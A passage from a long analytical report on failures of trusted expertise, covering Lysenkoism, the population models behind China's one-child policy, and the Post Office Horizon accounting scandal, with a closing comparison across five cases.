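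His supporters kept their influence much longer. The official who had chaired the 1948 session led the agricultural academy until 1978, and an unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### Dictatorship, farming or science?

Historians agree on most of these events but not on what caused them. Zhores Medvedev and Valery Soyfer, two Soviet biologists who later lived in exile, mainly blame the dictatorship. Medvedev's *The Rise and Fall of T. D. Lysenko* (1969) and Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994) describe Lysenko as a man with little scientific ability who won because Stalin and then Khrushchev protected him and the police suppressed his opponents.

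Joravsky thought that Marxist philosophy had little to do with Lysenko's rise. He attributed it to a farming crisis combined with political bosses who believed they could judge practical results without help from scientists. East Germany offers some support for his view, since it was a Communist state where hardly any biologists followed Michurinism.

Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) describes scientists and Party officials as dependent on each other. Biologists on both sides sought Party patrons and learned to argue in the Party's language, and the Cold War tipped the balance in Lysenko's favor in 1948. Kojevnikov similarly describes scientists playing by Party rules.

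Roll-Hansen spreads the responsibility most widely. He stresses that Lysenko's bad science grew out of sound research, that established scientists encouraged him, and that a policy of demanding practical results from science advanced his career. In a later essay, *Wishful Science* (2008), he treats the affair as a conflict between scientific truthfulness and political loyalty, which scientists in liberal democracies also face.

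Roll-Hansen is convincing about the years up to about 1935. Vavilov did help Lysenko, and the experts of 1929 did call vernalisation promising, but they also asked for thorough tests, which the government refused to wait for. Lysenko kept rising after 1935, even though the evidence had turned against him and most geneticists and agronomists opposed him. Support from Stalin, rather than from scientists, can explain that. An honest mistake about a new technique had turned into capture, with Stalin approving the doctrine and the police removing many of those who disputed it.

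### Why physics kept its theories

Physics is a useful comparison because Soviet physicists lived under the same government and heard many of the same accusations, but kept relativity and quantum mechanics. Party philosophers called both theories "idealist", meaning incompatible with a material world that exists independently of the mind, and Lysenko said the same about genes.

The danger seemed greatest in early 1949. The Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy of Sciences were planning a conference of 600 physicists for 21–26 March, and some of those involved wanted to model it on Lysenko's session. The organising committee met 41 times, but the conference did not take place.

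According to the popular story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear project, warned his political supervisor, Lavrenty Beria, that there could be no atomic bomb without the two theories. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* repeats this story, and Borinskaya and colleagues also say that only the military value of nuclear research stopped the meeting. Kojevnikov found no document supporting the story. Pechenkin's *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (2025) confirms that the reason for the cancellation remains undocumented.

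Kojevnikov also doubts that the conference would have banned any theory. He sees the dispute as a quarrel between physicists at Moscow University and their more privileged colleagues at the Academy of Sciences. Ichikawa (2013), in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, traces much of the bitterness to the wartime evacuation, which sent the two groups to different places and widened the rift. In its draft resolution, the committee criticised individual physicists, several of them very eminent, for admiring the West or spreading idealist ideas, and requested more research money and graduate students for the universities. Careers would have suffered, but nobody on the committee had attacked quantum mechanics itself.

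A weaker version of the claim has better evidence. The committee's critics left the physicists on the bomb project alone. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues from extensive material that physicists used their value to the weapons programme to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, concludes that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". Both could be right even if Kurchatov never spoke to Beria about the conference. In March 1949 the first Soviet test was five months away, and officials would have known without being told that it was a bad time to upset physicists.

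If the bomb saved the theories of modern physics, sciences with no military value should have fared as badly as genetics. Some did suffer badly. In 1950, official meetings on physiology and cell biology praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells emerge from unstructured matter. Chemistry suffered less. Critics attacked the theory of resonance, which describes a molecule as a blend of several possible structures, but Pechenkin finds that the campaign sent nobody to prison and led to no significant changes in personnel, though he thinks it did moral harm by encouraging conformity. Physicists had also kept their theories when philosophers attacked them from the 1920s onward, long before the bomb project.

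Physicists had two other advantages over biologists. Lysenko ran his own academy, so he could call a session and settle its result before the Academy of Sciences reacted. The university physicists had no academy of their own. Three months after Lysenko's session, Sergei Vavilov saw the ministry's first plan for the physics conference and added the Academy of Sciences to it by hand, which gave the Academy a say.

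Physicists also had the advantage that their results were easy to check. Beria watched the bomb test of August 1949 himself and could see that it worked. No one could check claims about wheat this way, because harvests depend on the weather and Moscow learned of them from figures reported by people who were afraid of the officials who read them.

Linguists had neither of these advantages, but they still recovered their theory. The followers of Nikolai Marr had tried to replace the comparative study of languages with a revolutionary doctrine, and they might have become the Lysenkoists of their field. In June 1950 Stalin joined the debate in *Pravda* and sided with the traditional scholars. His opinion decided the dispute, as it had when the geneticists lost two years earlier.

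## Population models and China's one-child policy

In September 1980 China's government adopted a policy limiting most couples to one child, which lasted until the end of 2015. Song Jian, a missile-guidance engineer, and two colleagues supplied much of the scientific case for it by using a computer to project China's population a hundred years ahead. Weapons work, which had protected some Soviet physicists from ideological attack, gave Song's team enough standing to advise China's government on a subject outside their field.

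### From missiles to births

Song studied in Moscow in the 1950s and later ran the cybernetics office of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' mathematics institute, according to Bacaër's *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics* (2011). He specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a satellite being brought into orbit, by changing the settings that affect it. His patron was Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme, whom UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes as Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser.

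In 1978 Song went to a congress on control theory in Helsinki and found that some Europeans were applying it to population. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* suggests that one inspiration was a paper co-written by the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, in which a population is "steered" to a chosen age profile by setting the birth rate. Deng Xiaoping, who had become China's leader after Mao's death, wanted income per head to rise quickly and was encouraging military scientists to work on civilian problems.

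The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reconstructed what happened next in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and her book *Just One Child* (2008). Song's team presented its results at a symposium in December 1979. A month later it published them in an economics journal, recommended a one-child policy, and sent the article to Qian. He endorsed it and forwarded it to the head of the birth planning administration. In February 1980 the leadership set a population ceiling of 1.2 billion for 2000, and in March the *People's Daily* printed the team's results. In April a commission of politicians and population specialists concluded that Deng's income target required a one-child policy.

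Greenhalgh traces Song's ideas to the Club of Rome, whose report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of resources, population and pollution to predict a global collapse. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* objects that Song's published chart only extrapolates population trends. The objection is right about Song's model, which doesn't include resources, pollution or the economy. But Song could have taken his alarm from the Club of Rome even if his equations came from somewhere else.

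### How the projections worked

The team divided the population by age and moved it forward one year at a time. If P(k, n) is the number of people aged k in year n, and m(k) is the share of them who die within a year, then

P(k + 1, n + 1) = (1 − m(k)) × P(k, n)

If 1% of 60-year-olds die in a year, a million of them become 990,000 people aged 61. The number of babies in the next year is

P(0, n + 1) = b × f × the sum over all ages k of h(k) × P(k, n)

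Here f is the proportion of births that are girls, which stands in for the share of women in each age group. The fraction of a woman's children that she has at age k is h(k), and b is the average number of children per woman. The team took f to be 0.487 and got the death rates, mothers' ages and 1978 age structure from sample surveys. The control variable was b, which the government was supposed to choose. The team held it constant for a century in each projection.

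With these inputs, a population replaces itself when b is 2.19. The figure is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because about 6% of girls die before the age at which they would have had children. At 3.0 children per woman, each generation is 37% larger than the one before. Bacaër gives the results:

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (the 1975 rate) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
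| 2.3 (the 1978 rate) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

At 2.3 children per woman, each generation would be only 5% larger than the last, yet the population would more than double from its 1980 level of 980 million because China had so many children and teenagers who had not yet started families. For the same reason, the population would keep growing for decades even at two children per woman, which is below replacement.

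### The target population

A control problem needs a target as well as a model. According to a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *An Economic and Humanitarian Case for Pressing China*, the team calculated an "ideal" population of 650 to 700 million a century ahead, about two thirds of the 1980 figure. The passage describes the basis for this number as shaky. To reach that target, fertility had to fall to one child per couple by 1985, stay there for 20 to 40 years, and then rise slowly to replacement.

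The case for one child depended heavily on this target. By the team's own figures, two children per woman would have stopped China's population growth at 1.53 billion. Anyone who wanted a stricter limit had to believe that this was far too many. Whether it was depended on future harvests, trade and technology, which the equations left out. As Bacaër remarks, mathematics can't show whether such an objective is appropriate. But a leader who couldn't follow the equations could easily have mistaken the target for one of the computer's results.

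### What the team assumed would stay the same

The most alarming projection, 4.26 billion people, assumed that the 1975 birth rate would last for a century, although it had already fallen. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that fertility dropped from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, one of the steepest declines ever recorded. The main cause was a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which made people marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Officials enforced it harshly, pressuring people to have abortions and sterilisations. At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility between 1970 and 2015 came before the one-child policy.

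The data were uncertain too. Song's team put fertility in 1978 at 2.3, well below the estimate of Whyte and colleagues. Interpolation between the team's own results shows that a constant rate of 2.7 or 2.8 would have produced between 3.2 and 3.6 billion people in 2080 instead of 2.12 billion. The low figure weakened the team's own case, so it isn't a sign of bias. But the projections were much less exact than they looked, because changing one survey figure could shift the result by more than a billion people.

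The model also left out people's reactions to the policy. Many families wanted a son, and some aborted girls. *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods* (Dessalles and Chou, 2020) reports that girls fell to about 45% of births, or 122 boys for every 100 girls. With so few girls, replacement requires about 2.37 children per woman instead of 2.19. *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?* (Wang, 2005) adds that credible birth reporting collapsed, so the policy damaged the data officials needed to judge its effects.

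Under the new rule, fertility dipped in 1980, then rebounded and fluctuated for most of the decade, despite 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions in 1983 alone. The government caused part of the rebound by neglecting late marriage while it concentrated on the one-child limit, and by passing a new marriage law that made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which accounts for at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981.

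The equations track every age group, so they could have shown how many old people each worker would have to support in 2030 or 2050. But the target was for total population, so a population of pensioners counted the same as an equally large one with plenty of young workers.

### Why critics had trouble answering

Social scientists objected, and some proposed a minimum gap between births instead of a limit of one, but nobody had modelled how well that would work. Dessalles and Chou modelled it forty years later, using birth and death rates from around 1980. In their model, a compulsory gap of about 20 months was enough to make the population shrink in the long run. The effect was weaker when they assumed that women would try to catch up after the wait. The model leaves out many social and economic influences on births, so it doesn't prove that spacing would have worked, but it shows that the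 same kind of mathematics could support a milder policy.

Few of the objectors could have done this in 1980. According to Hot Air's *It Took a Rocket Scientist to Engineer China's Catastrophic Baby Bust* (2024), Mao's Red Guards had persecuted social scientists during the Cultural Revolution, while military researchers had partial protection. Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the one-child policy while officials were still drafting it, had taught himself demography. Marketplace (2010) reports that he never went to university because the schools shut down just after he graduated.

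Computers were also scarce outside the military. Bacaër says the projections required one, since each involved thousands of additions and multiplications. But a rougher version, with five-year age groups, would take only about 500 multiplications, which one person could do in a day with a desk calculator. People could also ask without a computer why fertility should stay at 3.0 for a century or why China should have 700 million people. The computer's larger advantage was probably prestige, since a critic who said that peasants would want sons had nothing that looked as precise as a set of curves running to 2080.

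Qian's endorsement added to this. Hardwig observed that laypeople can check an expert only by asking other experts. Qian was well placed to judge Song's mathematics but, like Song, he was a rocket scientist with no special knowledge of how families decide to have children.

### What the leaders had already decided

Greenhalgh argues that Song's science broke a political deadlock and that he persuaded China's leaders that his solution was "the only way out". *Song Jian* (2011), a flattering profile in the state-run China Daily, also says that his theory helped the leadership form the one-child policy.

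Whyte and colleagues, who draw on Greenhalgh and a 2014 history by Liang, emphasize the politicians' role more. They say the leadership was already considering a one-child policy in 1978, because it was looking for any way to raise growth per head, and that Song's projections gave the policy a scientific-sounding justification. They also say Chen Muhua, the official in charge of tightening birth control, played a critical role.

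The number of operations supports them. Female sterilisations rose from 2.51 million in 1978 to 5.29 million in 1979, and abortions from 5.39 million to 7.86 million. Most of the increase must have come before Song's team presented its results that December, so the government was tightening the limits without his help. But it could still have been undecided between one child and two. On Greenhalgh's account, as Bacaër summarises it, the leaders already wanted stricter control but were hesitating over how strict to make it.

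Records of the leaders' meetings could settle much of the dispute over Song's role. If drafts from 1978 or early 1979 already set a limit of one child for nearly everyone, his projections can't have been the cause. If the drafts allowed two, and officials changed them after reading his paper, Greenhalgh is right about his influence. It would also help to know whether anyone in power asked for a projection of a two-child limit. Whyte and colleagues say that the record of the decision is still unclear, and Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the policy's origins have been "black-boxed" in China.

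Whether Song changed the leaders' minds affects what kind of failure this was. If he did, it was mostly an honest failure, made worse because so few people could challenge him. If they had already made up their minds, his position was more like that of a rating agency chosen by a bank that had shopped around for a favorable rating. He could have been sincere and still have owed his influence to giving the answer the leaders wanted. The evidence best fits a mixture in which the politicians chose the direction and Song made the strictest version look unavoidable.

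### Two children in Yicheng

Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, provides a partial test of the policy. According to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*, Liang proposed in 1984 letting couples have two children if they married late and waited between births, and the experiment began in Yicheng in July 1985. Rural women had to wait until 23 to marry, 24 to have a first child and 30 to have a second. The rules were still coercive, because couples had to accept sterilisation after the second birth and the county punished third births.

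Yicheng's population did not explode as local officials had feared. It grew by 22.8% from 1982 to 2010, compared with 29.8% nationally and 41.2% in Shanxi, according to China Daily (2013). The county had 101.6 men for every 100 women, compared with 105.2 nationally. China Daily (2011) reports that in the 2000 census, 0.7% of Yicheng's families had more children than the rules allowed, compared with 4.29% nationally.

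These comparisons make the two-child policy look better than it was. In 1984, before the experiment, Yicheng had 11 births per 1,000 people, while other Shanxi counties averaged 14.4. Liang also chose Yicheng partly because people there supported the idea. In the other places that allowed two children, population growth depended on migration as well as births. Between 2000 and 2010, Chengde grew more slowly than the country, Enshi shrank by 12% because workers left, and Jiuquan grew by 11.8%, twice the national rate, according to another China Daily report (2013).

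Qin and Wang (2017), in *Too early or too late*, made a fairer comparison. They built a "synthetic Yicheng", a weighted mix of five other Shanxi counties and districts whose combined birth rate had closely followed Yicheng's from 1972 to 1984. If the mix was a good match, its later birth rate shows roughly what Yicheng's would have been under the one-child policy.

Qin and Wang found no significant difference in birth rates between Yicheng and the five comparison places from 1985 to 1990, when officials enforced both policies loosely. Yicheng then had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people in 2000, and 1.97 more in 2010. So allowing a second child raised the birth rate slightly, though the raw growth figures don't show this. Two extra births per 1,000 people a year would make a population about 6% larger after 30 years. The true effect may be even smaller, because the five places were more urban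 than Yicheng and would probably have had fewer births anyway.

In Song's projections, the choice between one child and two mattered far more than it did in Yicheng. By 2050, a two-child China would have had over 50% more people than a one-child China. At Yicheng's rate, the gap after 70 years would be about 15%. The comparison is rough, partly because the one-child policy let many rural couples try again if their first child was a girl. But it shows a basic weakness in treating fertility as a control variable, because the number of children people had depended on what they wanted and how far they obeyed, as well as on the limit the government set.

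### The end of the policy

Yicheng's results did little to change national policy for decades. By the 1990s, local officials who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion or even their jobs, even if the economy was doing well, so they had a strong incentive to keep enforcing the limits.

The government also claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study that extended the 1950 to 1970 birth-rate trend in a straight line and counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented. The projected birth rate for 1998 was 29% higher than the average of 16 countries with similar rates in 1970 and no compulsory birth control. The study estimated that 338 million births were prevented from 1970 to 1998. Officials later raised this to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child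 policy with the fall in the birth rate during the 1970s. Some demographers still defend a figure of that size.

In 2013 the leadership decided to allow a second child if either parent was an only child, and from 1 January 2016 it allowed all married couples two children. Forecasters again disagreed widely about the effects. Qin and Wang cite one projection of at most 6 million extra births in a year, and another of almost 20 million in the first year, with fertility rising to 3.0.

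China has since abolished its birth quotas, but the expected baby boom never came, according to Polytechnique Insights. Fertility is below 1.4 children per woman, and the United Nations estimates that the population could fall below a billion by 2070. The government now worries about a labor shortage and is promoting industrial robots to compensate.

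## The Post Office Horizon system

Horizon is the accounting system that British post offices began to use in 1999. For years its errors made money seem to be missing from branches that had lost nothing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as debts owed by the people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Unlike China's leaders, who could have rejected Song's projections, the people who ran post offices couldn't reject Horizon's figures, because the Post Office enforced them and the courts presumed they were right.

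The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought the prosecutions in England and Wales, from 2000 until autumn 2013. Public prosecutors brought those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, some of them after 2013. Thousands of other people had to cover losses that had never happened. Families told the Post Office of 13 people who they believe killed themselves because of Horizon. Sir Wyn had no power to decide whether Horizon caused the deaths, but he doesn't rule it out.

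### From paper accounts to Horizon

Horizon began as a project to pay state benefits by card. When that failed in 1999, the Post Office and the supplier, ICL Pathway (later part of Fujitsu), adapted the system to replace the branches' paper accounts. It went on to handle about 6 million transactions a day.

Postmasters are self-employed and run a branch under contract, often inside their own shop. At the end of each trading period they counted their cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's total. If they had less than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually expected them to pay the difference. Some who couldn't pay or explain the shortfall declared cash they didn't have to keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

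Bookkeepers catch many mistakes by entering every transaction twice. When a branch sells a £5 item, its stock falls by £5 and its cash rises by £5, so an error in one column unbalances the books. But if a computer repeats a whole transaction, the books still balance because both columns change by the same amount. Only a cash count will reveal the discrepancy, and it can't show whether the computer or a person caused it.

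### How £8,000 became £32,000

In the postmasters' High Court case against the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser examined 29 suspected faults in Horizon one by one. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes in detail the Dalmellington fault, named after a branch in Scotland. Some postmasters also served remote places for a few hours a week from a van or village hall, carrying cash there in a barcoded pouch. In October 2015 the Dalmellington postmaster tried to transfer £8,000 this way.

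1. Horizon had logged the user out automatically. This should have closed a small program that ran at log-on, but the program stayed on a list of unfinished tasks.
2. The user logged in again and entered the £8,000 pouch. Horizon recorded the transfer and printed a receipt.
3. Horizon then checked the list, found the old program on it and treated the transfer as incomplete. The delivery screen stayed open, and the Enter key still worked.
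4. The user pressed Enter three more times. Each time, Horizon recorded another £8,000.

The accounts now showed a delivery of £32,000, but the pouch had held £8,000. Anyone who counted the cash would have found £24,000 missing.

Fujitsu searched its records for pouches that Horizon had entered more than once, and found 112 possible cases since February 2010. Postmasters or Post Office staff had corrected 108 of them at the time, and Fraser saw no evidence that this bug had cost any postmaster money. But they had treated each case as an isolated mistake, and for five years neither company knew that the software was the cause. The Post Office's barrister argued that an outsider couldn't have told the bug from a clerk accidentally entering a pouch twice. Fraser thought this helped the postmasters' case, since a software fault could pass for human error.

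### The same fault in many branches

The two sides' experts agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs causing lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. However, Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists at least five of the 29 as having no effect on the accounts.

Some of the other bugs were old and well known inside Fujitsu. One that disrupted cash transfers within a branch lasted from 2000 to 2010. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the postmasters.

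Another bug made old figures reappear a year later in the accounts of 14 branches. One branch appeared to lose £9,799.88, while another gained £3,100. The first time this happened, the two branches with the largest discrepancies complained to the Post Office. The Post Office wrote off the amounts and didn't ask Fujitsu to investigate, so the same thing happened the next year. This time a branch's complaint reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu's engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

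Postmasters couldn't make these connections because each saw the accounts of only one branch. Many remember the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, has described following the helpline's instructions and watching a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

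Carelessness or theft may well explain a single loss, but it is much harder to explain hundreds of similar losses that way when the people reporting them have never met and have no history of dishonesty. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see all the reports. Each postmaster who believed the helpline had reason to blame themselves or their staff and keep quiet, which is the loss of scattered observations that Jäger warned about. The pattern became public only in 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters. That year, former postmaster Alan Bates and others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

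### Who else could change the accounts

A shortfall is stronger evidence against a postmaster if nobody outside the branch could have altered its accounts. For years the Post Office denied that Fujitsu could alter accounts without the postmaster's knowledge. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, contradicted this on BBC television in 2015. In his main judgment in 2019, Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change and delete branch data remotely. In the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, staff could also make an entry look as though someone in the branch had made it.

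Engineers had ordinary reasons to use this access. In 2010, for example, a bug affected about 60 branches, and Fujitsu inserted a correction directly into the accounts of one of those branches. Even without misuse, the access mattered in court because it meant a disputed entry might have come from outside the branch, a possibility that the Post Office had told defendants to rule out.

### The presumption that computers work

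Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer's records as evidence only if they proved that it had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. This rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing it, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act. From 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. If a defendant could show that it might have been faulty, the prosecution had to prove that it had worked.

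This was a form of mandated reliance, like the financial rules that made investors depend on credit ratings. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* repeats the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. The Dalmellington bug could be invisible to the person using the system, and afterwards it looked like that person's mistake.

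The Post Office had supported the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. It must have responded before the Commission's 1997 report, when Horizon had not yet arrived in branches, so it can't have been trying to protect Horizon from evidence of its bugs. But the change did remove the need to prove in each prosecution that Horizon had been working.

The old rule was also easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could have found someone at Fujitsu to say the same about Horizon.

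A presumption of reliability may sound reasonable for a system that is nearly always right, but courts see only the cases where something seems to have gone wrong. Suppose that in one year theft causes large shortfalls at 30 of 12,000 branches, and software errors cause them at another 10. Horizon has invented a large shortfall at only one branch in 1,200. Yet if the Post Office prosecutes everyone with a large shortfall, a quarter of the defendants are innocent. (The real proportions are unknown, and honest mistakes by staff would add more innocent people.)

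### Why defendants couldn't prove a fault

To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence that Horizon might have failed. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's fault reports and its audit data, the full record of each branch's transactions, but postmasters had neither. Fraser found that even the Post Office's own management reports would have been wrong in the case of the recycled figures, although the correct amounts could have been worked out from the audit data.

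Prosecutors have a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it was responsible for disclosing evidence that would have undermined its own claim for the money.

Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 and blamed Horizon for her shortfalls. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer as a witness. On 29 September he had written an internal report on the bug that affected about 60 branches, but the jury never heard about it. That bug occurred in the version of Horizon introduced in 2010, so it can't have caused her earlier shortfalls. Evidence of it would still have helped her show that Horizon could produce false figures. Misra was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

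Many defendants never contested the evidence at a trial. The Post Office often charged postmasters with both theft and false accounting. The inquiry report explains that a competent defence lawyer would have warned them that a theft conviction probably meant immediate prison, while pleading guilty to false accounting probably didn't. An innocent person could therefore have good reason to plead guilty. These convictions appeared to confirm Horizon's figures, although the defendants had no independent knowledge of whether the figures were right.

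Between 50 and 60 of the people prosecuted were not convicted. The Post Office continued to insist that Horizon was reliable.

### How the convictions came undone

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to review Horizon. By their interim report in July 2013, they had found no system-wide problem, but they reported two faults that had affected 76 branches. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped its Horizon prosecutions that autumn, but it didn't tell the people already convicted about Clarke's advice.

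The Post Office set up a mediation scheme for postmasters and closed it in March 2015. In its final report a month later, Second Sight said the Post Office had withheld documents the investigators needed and had charged people with theft without enough evidence. The Post Office rejected these criticisms.

Bates and about 555 other claimants then took the Post Office to court. The Post Office settled with them in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. Days later Fraser published his judgment on Horizon. He condemned the Post Office's "institutional obstinacy" and, as the Law Gazette reported, compared its denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

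His findings gave convicted postmasters the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the Post Office had made fair trials impossible by failing to investigate and disclose evidence properly, and that prosecuting these cases at all had been an affront to the public conscience.

Other appeals moved slowly until January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about Bates and public anger forced the government to act. That May, Parliament passed a law that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland passed its own. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions in the Post Office's own prosecutions. Because Parliament didn't examine each case, it may have cleared some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk to avoid years of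 further appeals.

### The bugs and the decision to deny them

Faulty software explains only part of what happened. Any accounting system of this size will have bugs, and the postmasters' own expert agreed under cross-examination that the Horizon he saw in 2019 was "relatively robust". Sir Wyn says later evidence has made him less sure of this. The Post Office could have warned branches about known faults and investigated disputed losses before demanding payment. It was able to correct an error when it accepted that there was one, as it did in the Dalmellington cases.

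According to the inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Only those who trusted Horizon made an honest mistake, so it matters which of them actually knew. Sir Wyn left the evidence on this question for a later volume. As of July 2026, the inquiry's website had announced only the first volume.

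The Post Office had a financial interest in treating shortfalls as real, because postmasters then owed it the money. It also controlled disclosure, so it could keep contrary evidence out of court. In this report's terms that was capture, even if the original bugs were honest failures. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, however, public prosecutors who had no claim to the missing money also obtained convictions with Horizon data. Their independence offered limited protection when the evidence came from the same computer system and the same company vouched for it.

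The Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and points out that no change to the presumption can stop people from misleading a court. This isn't a strong defence of the presumption, because a rule that made the prosecution prove Horizon's reliability would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask for the fault reports, and someone at Fujitsu would have had to answer questions about them. That person could still have lied, but an honest witness might have mentioned the bugs.

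### Redress, older software and the unfinished review

By 30 September 2026 the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.731 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October the government set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for new claims over convictions. It also announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

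One such program, Capture, ran in some branches between 1992 and 2000. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll found that it, too, was likely to have been faulty (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*). Two convictions linked to Capture have reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing the appeals. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, says it isn't clear how far those prosecutions relied on Capture, and that other evidence may support the convictions. The board that advises the government on Horizon compensation called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant" (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, June 2026). Railton could be right about these cases, but the courts can test his argument only if they see all the surviving evidence about Capture, including any the Post Office holds.

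The legal presumption still stands. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry proposed that any change cover material generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It was also concerned about delays, because so many prosecutions now involve computer evidence. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

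Going back to the 1984 rule might not be enough. The research project Probable Futures told the ministry that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Horizon's engineers could find a line of code that failed and say what it should have done. But a program that estimates how likely two faces are to match can work as designed and still pick out the wrong person, so a court could not decide whether to believe it from proof that the computer was "operating properly".

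## What the five cases share and what they can prove

The same six questions apply to all five failures.

| | Credit ratings | Iraq's weapons | Lysenko | One-child policy | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What made people rely on the source? | Capital rules and limits on funds | Custom, and secret evidence that few others had | Party approval, compulsory from 1948 | Government policy from 1980 | Contracts, and from 2000 a legal presumption |
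| Who chose or paid it? | The banks selling the securities | The government | Stalin, then Khrushchev | The state, with backing from Song's patron | The Post Office |
| How many independent judgements stood behind it? | Fewer than the two or three on show | Several on the tubes, about one on the mobile factories | One after 1948 | One set of projections | One computer system |
| What happened to dissent? | Bankers took deals to a rival agency | The Estimate printed it, but the majority prevailed | Dismissal, prison or death | Officials allowed local trials, then took little notice | Blame, debt or prosecution |
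| How soon could reality answer? | Two or three years | Months for inspectors, two years for a full search | A few harvests | 15 years or more | At the next cash count, but without showing the cause |
| What ended the failure? | House prices fell, 2007 | The search after the invasion, 2004 | Khrushchev's removal, 1964 | A change of policy as the population aged, 2015 | The postmasters' lawsuit, 2019 |

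The last two rows often don't match. Konstantinov's trials had shown by 1936 that vernalisation gained almost nothing, but Lysenko kept his power for another 28 years. United Nations inspectors had found no Iraqi stockpiles before the invasion, but the American search team's full report is dated 30 September 2004 in the CIA's *Reflections on Readings 911*, almost two years after the Estimate. Only the credit ratings collapsed about as soon as the evidence against them became clear.

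### The people who were right early

In most of the cases, someone had the right answer or a well-founded doubt long before the failure ended. Horizon is the clearest example. The Post Office installed it at Julie Wolstenholme's branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, in February 2000 and ended her contract that December, according to a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023). The Post Office then pursued her for £25,000. In *A spotlight on... the Post Office Horizon Scandal*, the IT specialist Jason Coyne told Mitra that he examined the branch's data in 2003 as a single joint expert, who serves both sides of a court case.

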